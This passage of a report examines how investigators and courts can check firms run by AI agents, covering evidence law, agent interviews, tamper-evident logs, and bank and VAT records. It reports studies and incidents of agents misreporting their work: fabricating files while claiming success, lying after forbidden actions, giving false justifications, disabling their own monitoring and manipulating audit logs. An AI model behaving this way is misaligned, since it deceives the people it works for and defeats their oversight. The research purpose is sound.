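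That figure is only as reliable as the reconstruction. Investigators have to guess the wording of the missing message, and the owner may have altered other parts of the context too. Once the rerun departs from what happened, somebody has to invent the supplier's replies. The agent may also behave differently if it detects a test. Either side could try thousands of variations and show the court only the results that helped its case, so the two sides should agree on the tests in advance. Fayyazi and colleagues similarly registered their main tests before they collected the data.

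### How American evidence law treats the answers

An AI agent can't take an oath, and prosecutors can't charge it with perjury. Lawyers can't depose it either, because a deposition requires a person. In a civil lawsuit, they can ask to inspect and test the company's electronic records and systems, and they can subpoena an outside firm, such as the AI developer, for the same access. Legally, questioning an agent is closer to this kind of testing than to hearing a witness. A judge may refuse the request if the burden is too great.

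Investigators can use an agent's answers as leads whether or not a court would admit them. If an agent points an SEC investigator to a backdated contract, the contract matters more than the agent's account of it.

At trial, the hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what somebody else said outside court to prove that it was true, because the other side can't cross-examine the absent speaker. But the federal rule defines a statement as an assertion by a person, so it doesn't cover an agent's own output. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay, because the program had made the assertion. The court said that judges should address possible machine error when deciding whether the evidence is authentic.

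The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to an AI's statements, since the rule's remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. So the rule may not exclude what an agent told an employee about a payment, even if it would exclude the same statement from a bookkeeper.

In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He would close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to AI. Courts would still admit some AI statements, because hearsay has many exceptions.

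That framework's rule on employee statements could work well for organizations with few human employees. A company's opponent can usually use what the company's employees said about their work against the company, but the company can't use the same remarks to clear itself. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a company could no longer benefit from answers it could shape. This could also hurt honest owners, as Rule 30(b)(6) can.

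A party that offers an agent's answers as evidence must also authenticate them, which means showing that they are what the party says they are. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this with evidence that the process or system that produced the answers "produces an accurate result". The standard is low, because the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably accept the evidence as genuine. The rule is poorly suited to AI agents, since a transcript can accurately record what an agent wrote even if every sentence in it is false. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines what might happen if the rule were repealed, and cites a committee memo's warning that repeal could have unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence.

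### The long wait for Rule 707

The committee has tried to regulate some AI evidence through a draft Rule 707. Judges already screen expert testimony under Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid this screening by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert. The draft rule would apply the same tests to that conclusion.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 until 16 February 2026. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the draft's term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face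 Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts.

On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side and, except in unusual cases, an expert. But it didn't publish the new version for comment, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

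The next meeting, in Boston on 15 October 2026, did not settle the matter. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, describes expert panels that struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and a committee that appeared split. It mentions no vote. In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario may move faster. *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that proposed rules there would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, how its developer trained it, and their prompts.

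Rule 707 probably wouldn't make much difference to interviews with agents. It would apply only to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An agent's opinion that some invoices look fraudulent might qualify, but "I paid the invoice because the owner told me to" is an ordinary claim about what happened. The expert who carried out any reruns would normally present them in court, and Rule 702 already covers experts.

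The note attached to the revised draft would be useful to judges even without the rule. It suggests asking what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. A company whose agents save nothing would have poor answers to all these questions.

### Proposed substitutes for cross-examination

Legal scholars began studying how to test machine evidence before companies used AI agents. Andrea Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that bad design, wrong inputs or careless operation can make a machine's output misleading, so courts need ways to test its credibility. Her proposals include standards for designing and operating the machines, pretrial access for the opposing party, reliability tests, and warnings to juries. She would also let lawyers challenge a machine's output by showing that it was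 inconsistent with the machine's other outputs. This method suits AI agents because lawyers can ask them the same question hundreds of times.

Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn, in *Beyond the Witness* (2019), distinguish witnesses from processes, such as a standard laboratory test. Cross-examining a technician may reveal little about whether the test works, so they would rather let the other side examine and test the process itself. The reasoning behind reruns is similar. But a laboratory runs the same test many times, whereas an agent's instructions and files can change every day. Even if an agent handled 10,000 ordinary invoices correctly, it may have received special instructions about the owner's cousin.

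Benjamin Welton's *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (2024) considers disclosure of source code, wider discovery, live testimony, and letting defendants experiment with the machine themselves. Source code is useful for a breath-alcohol device because it contains the formula the device applies, but an AI model's behaviour mostly comes from billions of numbers that no lawyer can interpret. The code around the model may still show which files the agent could open and what it saved, but experimenting with the whole system would usually reveal more about why the agent paid a particular invoice.

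In *Human Confrontation*, Coleman (2026) argues that none of this is enough in a criminal trial. The US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, which he thinks protects their dignity as well as the reliability of the evidence. In his view, showing a defendant code can't replace a human accuser who has to face the defendant. If the prosecution relies on a machine's statement instead of human testimony, Coleman would make it produce a "proximate witness", a person closely connected to the machine who can testify on its behalf. Courts would consider the person's involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility, and would exclude the statement if nobody was suitable.

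A proximate witness may be hard to find at a company with two employees. The owner is the obvious candidate because he gave the agent its instructions and is responsible for its work. But in a fraud case he may be the defendant, and prosecutors can't force a defendant to testify. An engineer from the AI developer could explain how the model works but would know nothing about the consultancy. Coleman suggests that a strict rule might encourage people to design systems with a suitable witness in mind. But if the lack of a witness kept his agents' statements out of court, a dishonest owner would have an incentive to design a system without one.

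Coleman's main concern is a defendant facing a machine that the police or a laboratory controls, but in an investigation of an organization with few human employees, the suspect controls the machine. The other side still needs access to it, and investigators also need to find out whether the suspect changed it before they arrived.

### Whether agents report their own actions truthfully

Agents sometimes give false accounts of what they have done, even without interference from their owners. At HurumoAI, the journalist's start-up, an investigator who interviewed the same agent every week would have heard the same account of invented progress, but only because the agent kept reading the same false note.

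ABC News reported a more serious case in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Two of OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a harmless kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI built the model and ran the agents, so it was much better placed to find an explanation than an outside investigator would be at most companies.

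Such falsehoods recur in experiments, though the rates vary enormously. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents and found that all of them hid failures from the user. In one type of case, an agent couldn't download a file, so it wrote a fake one and reported success.

A newer test, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. It used 477 versions of the tasks that put the agent under pressure, such as a broken tool or a search limit. It compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and counted a report that admitted failure as honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled users most often. In one run it used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted everything the user wanted gone. GPT-6 Astra had few misleading reports, and Claude Opus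 5 had none in the runs where the evaluation could reach a verdict.

These differences should not reassure a court much, since the company chooses the model. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' test was also an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was one of the nine models tested and did relatively badly. But the test illustrates how plausible a false report can be. One agent, asked to forward a return label that it couldn't open, wrote its own label file, sent it under the original name, and reported success. It scored higher for completing the task than an agent that admitted the problem. An investigator with only the agent's report and a copy of the email might have believed the report.

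Fayyazi and colleagues looked specifically at reports about misconduct, which are the ones investigators care about. They tested four open-weight models in simulated workplaces. After reading a fact that showed an action was forbidden, the agents still took the action in between 2% and 13% of runs. They then gave a false report in the following share of those cases:

| Model | Forbidden action taken | False report afterwards |
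|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |

Even for Muse, these false reports occurred in only about 2% of all runs, so an agent's reports could be accurate nearly all the time and still be unreliable about wrongdoing. An auditor who checked a random sample of reports might conclude that the agent was trustworthy. These models are fairly small, and the strongest models may do better, but a company could legally run any of these smaller ones.

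Some of the agents also created a misleading record by taking the forbidden action, asking for permission as if they hadn't, and, when the answer was no, reporting that they had been unable to do it. Across 1,081 violations, the report was false in 70% of the cases with such a late request and 8% of the others. Showing the agent the true record before it reported reduced false reports after these late requests only from 80% to 71%. An investigator therefore can't count on getting the truth by confronting an agent with the evidence, as a lawyer might confront a human witness.

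Asking an agent to be honest doesn't seem to be enough either, and unlike a witness's oath, the request isn't backed by the threat of prison for lying. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents spoke for employees who were dividing up work in a group chat. Some employees had a confidential reason for wanting a particular task, so their agents had to mislead the others, reveal the secret or refuse to explain. A sentence telling the agents to be honest didn't resolve this conflict. One agent refused an unpopular task and two minutes later wrote about it, "One of us has said they won't, and it isn't me."

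### Whether they can explain their reasons

An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions, because no bank or supplier has a record of them. The agent may also have written down false reasons at the time. Fayyazi and colleagues examined customer-service tests of older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the agents made 227 changes that broke the rules. Before 26% of these changes, the agent told the customer something false that made the change look allowed, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The agents made no such false statements before the 667 permitted changes. A restored agent that read one of these conversations might well repeat the false reason.

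Models can sometimes describe their own decisions accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a model to make certain decisions and asked it how it was making them. At one point in training, the model scored 0.92 on the decisions, and its score for describing them faithfully had risen sharply to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe them. But the accurate descriptions appeared much later in training than the behaviour, so a model may be good at a task before it can say how it does it. The paper also distinguishes a description that is true because the model has some access to its own workings from one that just happens to be true, and a cross-examiner could not easily tell them apart.

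Human witnesses can also be wrong about why they acted. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. A bookkeeper's explanation of why she approved an invoice may be equally unreliable. Her testimony is more useful on what she saw and heard, such as the finance director asking for an earlier date on the contract.

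### Where an agent is better than a person

The stocking experiment worked because the researchers knew the right answer. As long as the records survive, investigators can rerun an agent's decision hundreds of times without the finance director's request and see whether it still approves the invoice, which they couldn't do with a human bookkeeper.

Investigators can also question a restored agent repeatedly without affecting its later answers, because each copy can start from the same saved state. A person would remember the earlier questions and might try to be consistent. Investigators could try 500 wordings of a question in parallel and see whether the answer depends on how they ask. Widely varying answers would suggest that the agent is guessing. Identical answers wouldn't prove much, since copies of one model aren't independent sources.

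Agents also have no salary to lose and no friendship with the owner, and they won't get tired or refuse another session. Direct questions sometimes work. Fayyazi and colleagues mention a test in which a model secretly replaced some data with zeros and reported "no operational errors", but disclosed the change when asked directly. However, agents may still act as if they feared dismissal. One of the pressures in AgentDecept was a notice threatening the agent's future eligibility, because such text could influence what a model reports whether or not the model has anything to fear.

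### An agent and a human witness compared

The comparison below assumes that the company's owner is under suspicion and that he still controls the agent's instructions and files.

| | Human employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for lying | Prison for perjury | None for the agent, though an owner who tampers with it may be obstructing justice |
| Grounds for refusing to answer | The privilege against self-incrimination | No privilege, but the owner can delete the records that make questioning worthwhile |
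| Independence from the owner | Has her own interests, and can get her own lawyer or quit | The owner writes its instructions and can change or replace it |
| Memory | Fades, but includes conversations that nobody recorded | Exact where the records survive, and missing where they don't |
| Explanations of its own conduct | Often partly invented afterwards | Also often invented, sometimes before or during the act |
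| Repeated questioning | Earlier interviews affect later answers | Can start fresh each time if restored |
| "What would you have done if...?" | She can only speculate | Investigators can run the test |
| Value of a second witness | High, if the two have not agreed on a story | Low, if the second is a copy of the same model |
| In court | The jury can watch her under cross-examination | The jury sees a transcript or hears an expert |

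## Activity logs written by the organization's own systems

An agent's activity log lists its inputs, outputs and actions, and includes many of the records needed to restore or rerun the agent. If these logs are good enough, firms run by AI agents might be easier to check than firms run by people.

### Why agents could be easier to check

Much of what people do at work, such as the dinner conversation between Sullivan and Ebbers at WorldCom, leaves no record. But agents work in text, and the owner's instructions, the invoices the agents read, their messages to each other and the payments they order all pass through software that can save a copy.

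Saving all this takes little time or disk space. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that adds about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes to each action. If each of the 200 agents at the two-person company took 10,000 actions a day, a year of entries would take up about 370 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Copies of the documents the agents read would need more space.

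Logs with labelled fields are also quick to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for the safety check on a harmful command returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of labelled fields returned only the right entry. The researchers invented both the incident and the queries, so real investigations may go less smoothly. Still, an inspector with such a log could check every invoice instead of a sample.

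A good log would also help an honest owner who has no human witnesses, because he could use it to show the court what his agents did.

Outsiders can use an activity log to verify what the organization did only if the log includes everything relevant, was accurate when written, has not been altered, is kept until somebody needs it, and is available to them.

### What a log entry contains

A draft standard on AI logging from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) lists the usual parts of an entry: the time, the source, the type of event, its severity and the data itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder has eight more specific fields. For one payment to the consultancy run by the owner's cousin, they might look like this:

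| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay invoice 117, for $250,000 |
| Rule checked | Payments above $100,000 need the owner's approval (policy version 3) |
| Human approval | The owner, 4 March, 10:02 |
| Action carried out | Bank transfer of $250,000 to the consultancy |
| Result | The bank accepted the transfer |
| Material used | Invoice 117 and the consultancy's contract |
| Software | Versions of the agent and its tools |
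| Delegation | The purchasing agent asked the payments agent to pay |

The recorder omits the model's written reasoning by design, partly because AI providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator would therefore see what the agent had read and proposed, but would have to infer why it acted.

Engineers decide what to log long before any dispute, mostly with a view to fixing bugs and saving money. ComplexDiscovery's tutorial for lawyers and investigators, *When the agent becomes a witness*, includes a model essay explaining how these choices limit what a log can later show.

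A log's granularity is its level of detail. A log may record that an agent made a payment but omit the amount and the recipient. If it records who approved an invoice but not how long the invoice was on that person's screen, outsiders can't tell from the log whether the person had time to read it.

Sampling means recording only some events. Suppose the company paid the consultancy its $3 million in 12 monthly instalments, and the company's system logged one action in 100 at random. The log would then have an 89% chance of containing none of the payments.

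Retention is how long the firm keeps each entry, which might be 30 days or 400. If an entry omits the model version, investigators don't know which model to restore for an interview or a rerun.

### Actions that never reach the log

A recorder captures only the actions that pass through it. The owner could phone his cousin, pay from another account, or run an extra agent with no recorder attached. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest a future version on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but it still wouldn't capture actions taken outside the system, such as the phone call.

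Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that cleverer analysis of the log can't solve this problem. For example, a firm might claim that a person approves every email its agent sends, and the agent's log might contain two emails, both approved. Those may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the log alone which one happened.

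To check a firm's claim that every outgoing email was approved, an auditor needs a second record, besides the firm's activity log, that would differ if the claim were false. One example is the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. If the list of approvals is complete, one unapproved email in the gateway log disproves the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email.

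In Zhao's example, different teams at the same firm export the gateway's log and the list of approvals. This could work at the 200-employee company, where a dishonest manager would need help from people on other teams. At the two-person company, the owner may control all three systems, so the second record has to come from another firm, such as an email provider.

An owner might also point to the log as proof that something never happened. The essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial argues that a missing entry should count as evidence only if someone first shows, from another source, that the system would have recorded the event. According to the essay, no known court decision has adopted this rule.

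### True records of false statements

Even a perfect log at HurumoAI would have recorded its agents' reports of progress they had made up. In another of Zhao's hypothetical examples, an agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate system that issues approvals has no record of an approval. The log entry shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under that user's account.

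Agents may also tamper with these logs. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, mentions recent reports of security incidents in which agents ignored instructions and manipulated records and audit logs. It asks how anyone can verify that an agent followed the rules if the agent can influence the evidence.

A dishonest owner may not need to falsify the log. His cousin's consultancy can send a convincing invoice for work it never did, and the agents can match the invoice to the contract, pay it and accurately record every step. The payment would then look like an ordinary purchase. The same invoice could fool a human bookkeeper, but she might have met the cousin, or noticed that nobody in the office had ever seen the consultancy's work.

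### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. In a hash-chained log, each entry's code depends on that entry and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry changes its code and all the codes that follow.

A reader can check a toy version by hand. It calculates each code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the payment in thousands of dollars, and keeping the last two digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous code.

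| Payment | Original code | Code if the owner changes $250,000 to $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, $12,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Consultancy, $250,000 | 34 | 09 |
| Advertising, $31,000 | 69 | 94 |
| Software, $18,000 | 01 | 76 |

If the owner changes only the payment, the old code of 34 no longer matches, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. But if he also recalculates every later code, as in the last column, the altered log is consistent. He then gets caught only if somebody else kept the original final code, 01.

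Real hashes are much longer and cover the whole entry. In the toy version, a payment of $350,000 would also produce 34, but it is practically impossible to find a second entry that matches a real hash.

An auditor can hold the codes without seeing the log, so the firm's secrets are safe. A timestamping company could hold them instead, or the firm could publish them on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain when the two sides of a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. They estimate that publishing codes for 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. At one action per second, the owner would have less than two minutes to alter an entry before its code was published.

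In their tests, a hash chain alone caught 90% of edits and deletions, missing only changes to the last entry, which has no later code to expose them. It caught none of the cases with two rival versions of the history, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the versions with the codes on the blockchain caught all of those cases. The owner has to declare in advance which set of published codes is his, or he could publish two histories and pick one later.

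*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that logs a firm runs entirely on its own systems may reveal tampering but still require outsiders to trust the firm. Zhao also cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a second log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

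Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder for an attacker who takes over a firm's computers at some point, and they promise to protect only entries made before the takeover. A dishonest owner controls the computers from the first day, so he can log a false entry and the chain will preserve it. But he can't revise the log after learning what investigators suspect, which makes it harder to fit his false entries to evidence that turns up later.

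### What firms must keep

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep these logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same duty for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

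These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

An agent that pays an online shop's invoices probably won't count as high-risk, so its owner may have no duty under these articles. Even where they apply, six months is a short time to keep logs. The IRS usually has three years to question a tax return, and WorldCom's fraud lasted about two years. Other laws make firms keep accounting records for longer, but those records would include the consultancy's invoice and not necessarily the owner's instructions to the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic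 protection against tampering.

The finished version of the standard, ISO/IEC 24970, should give more detailed guidance. It went to its final ballot on 28 August 2026. The 2025 draft would require organizations to explain how they decide which events to log, and to document how long they keep the data and what happens when the log's memory is full. An investigator could use this to work out what a log should contain. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that a European companion standard is meant to link ISO/IEC 24970 to the AI Act, so that regulators presume a firm complies with the Act if it follows the companion standard.

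Under the draft, firms choose which events to record mainly by assessing risk. That is sensible for detecting faulty software, but an owner who commits tax fraud is unlikely to list it as a risk. Delaware's draft law for companies run entirely by AI would also require a detailed activity log.

### Who can get the log

When Article 21 of the Act takes effect, authorities will be able to demand logs from the provider of a high-risk system if they give reasons, but only logs that the provider controls. Courts and tax inspectors can already demand a firm's records under their ordinary powers, whether or not a court would later admit an agent's statements as evidence. A reporter usually can't demand anything, so the two-person company can decline to show her its log.

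Besides the log itself, investigators should request the logging specification, the history of the retention policy, and the settings for sampling and redaction (removing sensitive content), as the ComplexDiscovery tutorial recommends. According to the tutorial, firms will probably resist the last request most, because those settings reveal what the log could have missed. If the firm has lost the entries and nobody else has a copy, codes held outside the firm prove only that a log once existed.

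### Who should hold it

The firm's AI provider is a natural choice to keep the logs instead of the firm. It receives everything the firm sends to its model and produces every reply, so it can record both without the firm's help. It also has many other customers and little reason to lie for one of them. But it learns whether the bank made a payment only if the firm's software passes the result back to the model. It also can't record work that the firm gives to another provider or to an open-weight model on the firm's own computers. An AI developer under investigation may also be its own provider.

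Providers don't keep all data either, and many customers don't want them to. ComplexDiscovery reports that in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a narrower, negotiated arrangement replaced a broad order to preserve data.

A regulator could instead receive a copy of each entry as the agent acts, so the owner could not later delete or withhold it. But the regulator would then hold customers' private messages and the trade secrets of every firm it covered, which would attract hackers. The firm's own software would also still determine what gets sent.

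The regulator would intrude much less if it held only the hash codes. One 32-byte code a day comes to about 12 kilobytes a year. If all 30 million American businesses without staff sent one a day, a year's codes would take up about 360 gigabytes, roughly as much as the log of the company with 200 agents. The owner could still claim to have lost his log, but he couldn't replace it with a more favorable one.

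The table applies the five questions about independent evidence to each arrangement, assuming the owner is the one with something to hide.

| | Firm holds everything | Firm holds the log, outsider holds the codes | AI provider keeps its own log | Regulator receives every entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change or delete it? | The owner | The owner can delete it, but can't change it unnoticed | The provider | The regulator |
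| Do the writer and holder have different interests from the owner? | No | Only the holder of the codes | Yes, unless it is the same company | The holder does, but the firm's software writes the entries |
| How many people must take part in falsifying it? | One | One before the code leaves, at least two afterwards | At least two | One before the entry leaves, at least two afterwards |
| What would falsifying it cost? | A few minutes' work | Little beforehand, a great deal afterwards | A great deal, but the owner can use another model | Little beforehand, a great deal afterwards |
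| Can an outsider compel someone to produce it? | Yes, if it still exists | Yes, and a missing log would be obvious | Yes, while the provider keeps it | The regulator already has it |

Keeping a log with an outsider can therefore stop an owner from changing it, and in some arrangements from deleting or withholding it. It protects much less against false or missing entries, because in most of these arrangements the owner's own software still writes the log. The AI provider's log is the exception, but it covers only what passes through the provider's model. To check the rest, an inspector needs records kept independently by someone who dealt with the firm, such as the bank that moved the $250,000.

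## Evidence held by banks, suppliers, customers and computing providers

The bank that moved the $250,000 has its own record of the transfer, which the company's owner can't edit. The bank is one of the company's counterparties, the people and organizations that deal with it. A company that replaces its staff with AI agents keeps most of its counterparties, so their records are the most promising substitute for what employees know.

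### What each party records

| Party | What it records | Why it wouldn't simply repeat the owner's story | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The date, amount and recipient of each payment | It risks its licence, and one customer is worth little to it | What the payment was for |
| Supplier | Orders, invoices and deliveries | It wants full payment | What the company did with the goods |
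| Customer | Its purchases and complaints | It wants what it paid for | How the company treated anyone else |
| Landlord | The size of the premises and the dates of the lease | It wants its rent | What work went on inside |
| Insurer | The company's statements about its business, and its claims | It can refuse to pay if the statements were false | Anything it never asked about |
| Electricity utility | Consumption at each meter | It wants payment for every unit | What the machines were doing |
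| Cloud or AI provider | The computing or tokens the company bought | It wants payment for every unit | Often, what the work was for |

An owner who hides profits from the tax authority may still show the true figure to a bank to get a loan, or to an insurer to get cover for lost profits. An inspector who obtains both the tax return and the loan or insurance application then has two contradictory statements from the same person.

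Some of these checks are unavailable when an organization has few employees, though. American insurers that cover workplace injuries usually audit a company's payroll, because the premium depends on it, but they have little to audit at a company with two employees. If the owner works from home, there is also no commercial landlord to ask.

A bank may not know whether a person or an agent ordered a payment. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that an agent using a customer's password looks the same as the customer to the bank's systems. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said they don't let outside agents log in this way, and Charles Schwab said it blocks unauthorized agents that try to move clients' money. Wells Fargo instead changed its terms to treat every payment by a customer's agent as authorized by the customer.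 This settles who bears the loss if an agent makes a mistake, but it also means an "authorized" payment in the bank's records doesn't prove that the owner knew about it.

Banks may eventually record more about agents. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) quotes an executive at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, who expects checks on agents to be financial firms' next compliance challenge after checks on customers. If each agent had its own credentials, bank records could at least distinguish its payments from its owner's.

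### How value-added tax sets buyer against seller

Value-added tax (VAT) shows how a state can use counterparties' records routinely. Each firm in a chain pays VAT on the difference between its sales and its purchases. Most countries have such a tax, but the United States doesn't. Chile's rate is 19%, so a table that passes through three firms would be taxed like this:

| | Sells for | Tax on the sale | Credit for tax on purchases | Pays the state |
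|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber company | $1,000 | $190 | $0 | $190 |
| Furniture maker | $3,000 | $570 | $190 | $380 |
| Shop | $5,000 | $950 | $570 | $380 |

The three firms pay $950 in total, which is 19% of the shop's price.

Suppose the furniture maker leaves its $3,000 sale out of its books to save $570. The shop will still record the purchase, because it needs the maker's invoice to claim its own $570 credit. An inspector who compares the two sets of books will find the missing sale. The maker could ask the shop to leave out the purchase too, but the shop would lose as much as the maker saved, so they would have no gain to share, unlike an employer and a worker who agree to hide wages.

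The check fails at the end of the chain, because the person who buys the table can't claim a credit and doesn't need a receipt. The shop can therefore hide the sale without anyone's help. It may then also want to hide that it bought the table from the maker, so that an inspector doesn't wonder where the table went, and the cheating can spread back up the chain.

None of this depends on how many people each firm employs, so a furniture maker run by AI agents would face the same problem as one with 200 employees. But a company that sells to the public, such as Medvi, is at the end of the chain, where VAT exposes the least.

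### The Chilean letters

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether this works. Working with the Chilean tax authority, she studied 445,734 firms, excluding the largest. The authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, telling them that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter.

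The median VAT payment rose by about 12% among firms that received the first wave of letters threatening an audit, and the effect took more than a year to fade. Two other letters, one praising Chileans' honesty about tax and one describing the tax authority's website, had no clear effect on the median payment, so the threat of an audit mattered more than hearing from the authority.

Pomeranz then looked at which figures the firms had changed. Among firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the threatening letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that reported higher consumer sales than a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was only 0.12 points, which could easily have been chance.

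An audit is more likely to expose a hidden sale to another firm than one to a consumer, because the buying firm has a record of it. If firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the letter should have made them correct their sales to other firms more. They corrected these less, which suggests that they had been hiding fewer of them. But sales to firms and to consumers may differ in other ways, so Pomeranz ran a second experiment to look for the mechanism.

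In the second experiment, the authority picked 5,600 tiny firms, mostly rural, that it suspected of evasion, and warned a random half that it would audit them. During the audits, it recorded whom each firm had traded with before the warning. Compared with the other firms' suppliers, the warned firms' suppliers became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier. The VAT declared by the warned firms' business customers did not change significantly. The theory predicts this, because a firm that expects an audit wants proper invoices from its suppliers, and the suppliers then have to declare those sales.

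A large earthquake and administrative delays meant that the authority audited only about 27% of the 5,600 firms. The warned and unwarned firms that remained were similar, so this probably didn't distort the result much. The experiment also revealed a weakness of VAT, since these firms had apparently been evading it for years even though their trading partners could have exposed them. Most Chilean firms kept their invoices in handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit, and a trading partner's records deter cheating only if somebody is likely to look at them.

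The letters also provide evidence on whether employees or customers make a firm honest. Smaller firms responded more strongly to the threat, as one would expect if fewer employees could inform on them. But smaller firms also sell more to consumers. When Pomeranz accounted for this, the difference between small and large firms shrank by between 40% and two thirds, depending on the measure. She warns against relying on the exact figures because firm size and consumer sales are closely related. Still, some of the honesty that people attribute to large workforces may come from selling to other businesses, which a firm run by AI agents can also do.

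### What firms did in Ecuador when they were caught

Even when counterparties expose a hidden sale, the state may not collect much more tax. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax authority sent to companies in 2011 and 2012. The authority asked each company to correct its return because it had declared less revenue than the total reported by its customers, banks and card processors.

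Only 10–20% of companies did so. Some notices were lost, but most companies seem to have ignored them, and the authority had limited legal power to pursue them.

The companies that did respond seem to have admitted only what they had to. When the notice gave the authority's figure, they raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and 36% matched the figure exactly. Without a figure, they raised it by only 36 cents per dollar. They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of extra revenue. A company that the authority had caught hiding $100,000 of sales would typically declare $93,000 more revenue and about $89,000 more costs, leaving less than $4,000 of extra profit to tax.

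Some of these costs may have been real. A company that hides sales may also leave out the matching costs to look small, then add them back when someone finds the sales. But the most common adjustment was to "Other Administrative Costs", which outsiders couldn't easily check. The authority had a minimum figure for each company's costs, drawn from supplier and customs records, but it needed an expensive audit to tell whether anything above that was false.

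This is a bigger problem at a company with few employees, because less of its spending goes on wages, which workers confirm on their own tax returns. VAT helps where it exists, because the company has to record what it pays an AI provider if it wants to claim a credit.

### When both records are false

Ecuador's tax authority also had to deal with suppliers that existed only to issue invoices. In *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023) studied 811 of these "ghost firms", whose customers used the invoices to claim costs they had never had. The buyer's record matches the seller's invoice, but both are false. A real supplier would have to pay tax on the sale, but a ghost firm can disappear before anyone collects the tax.

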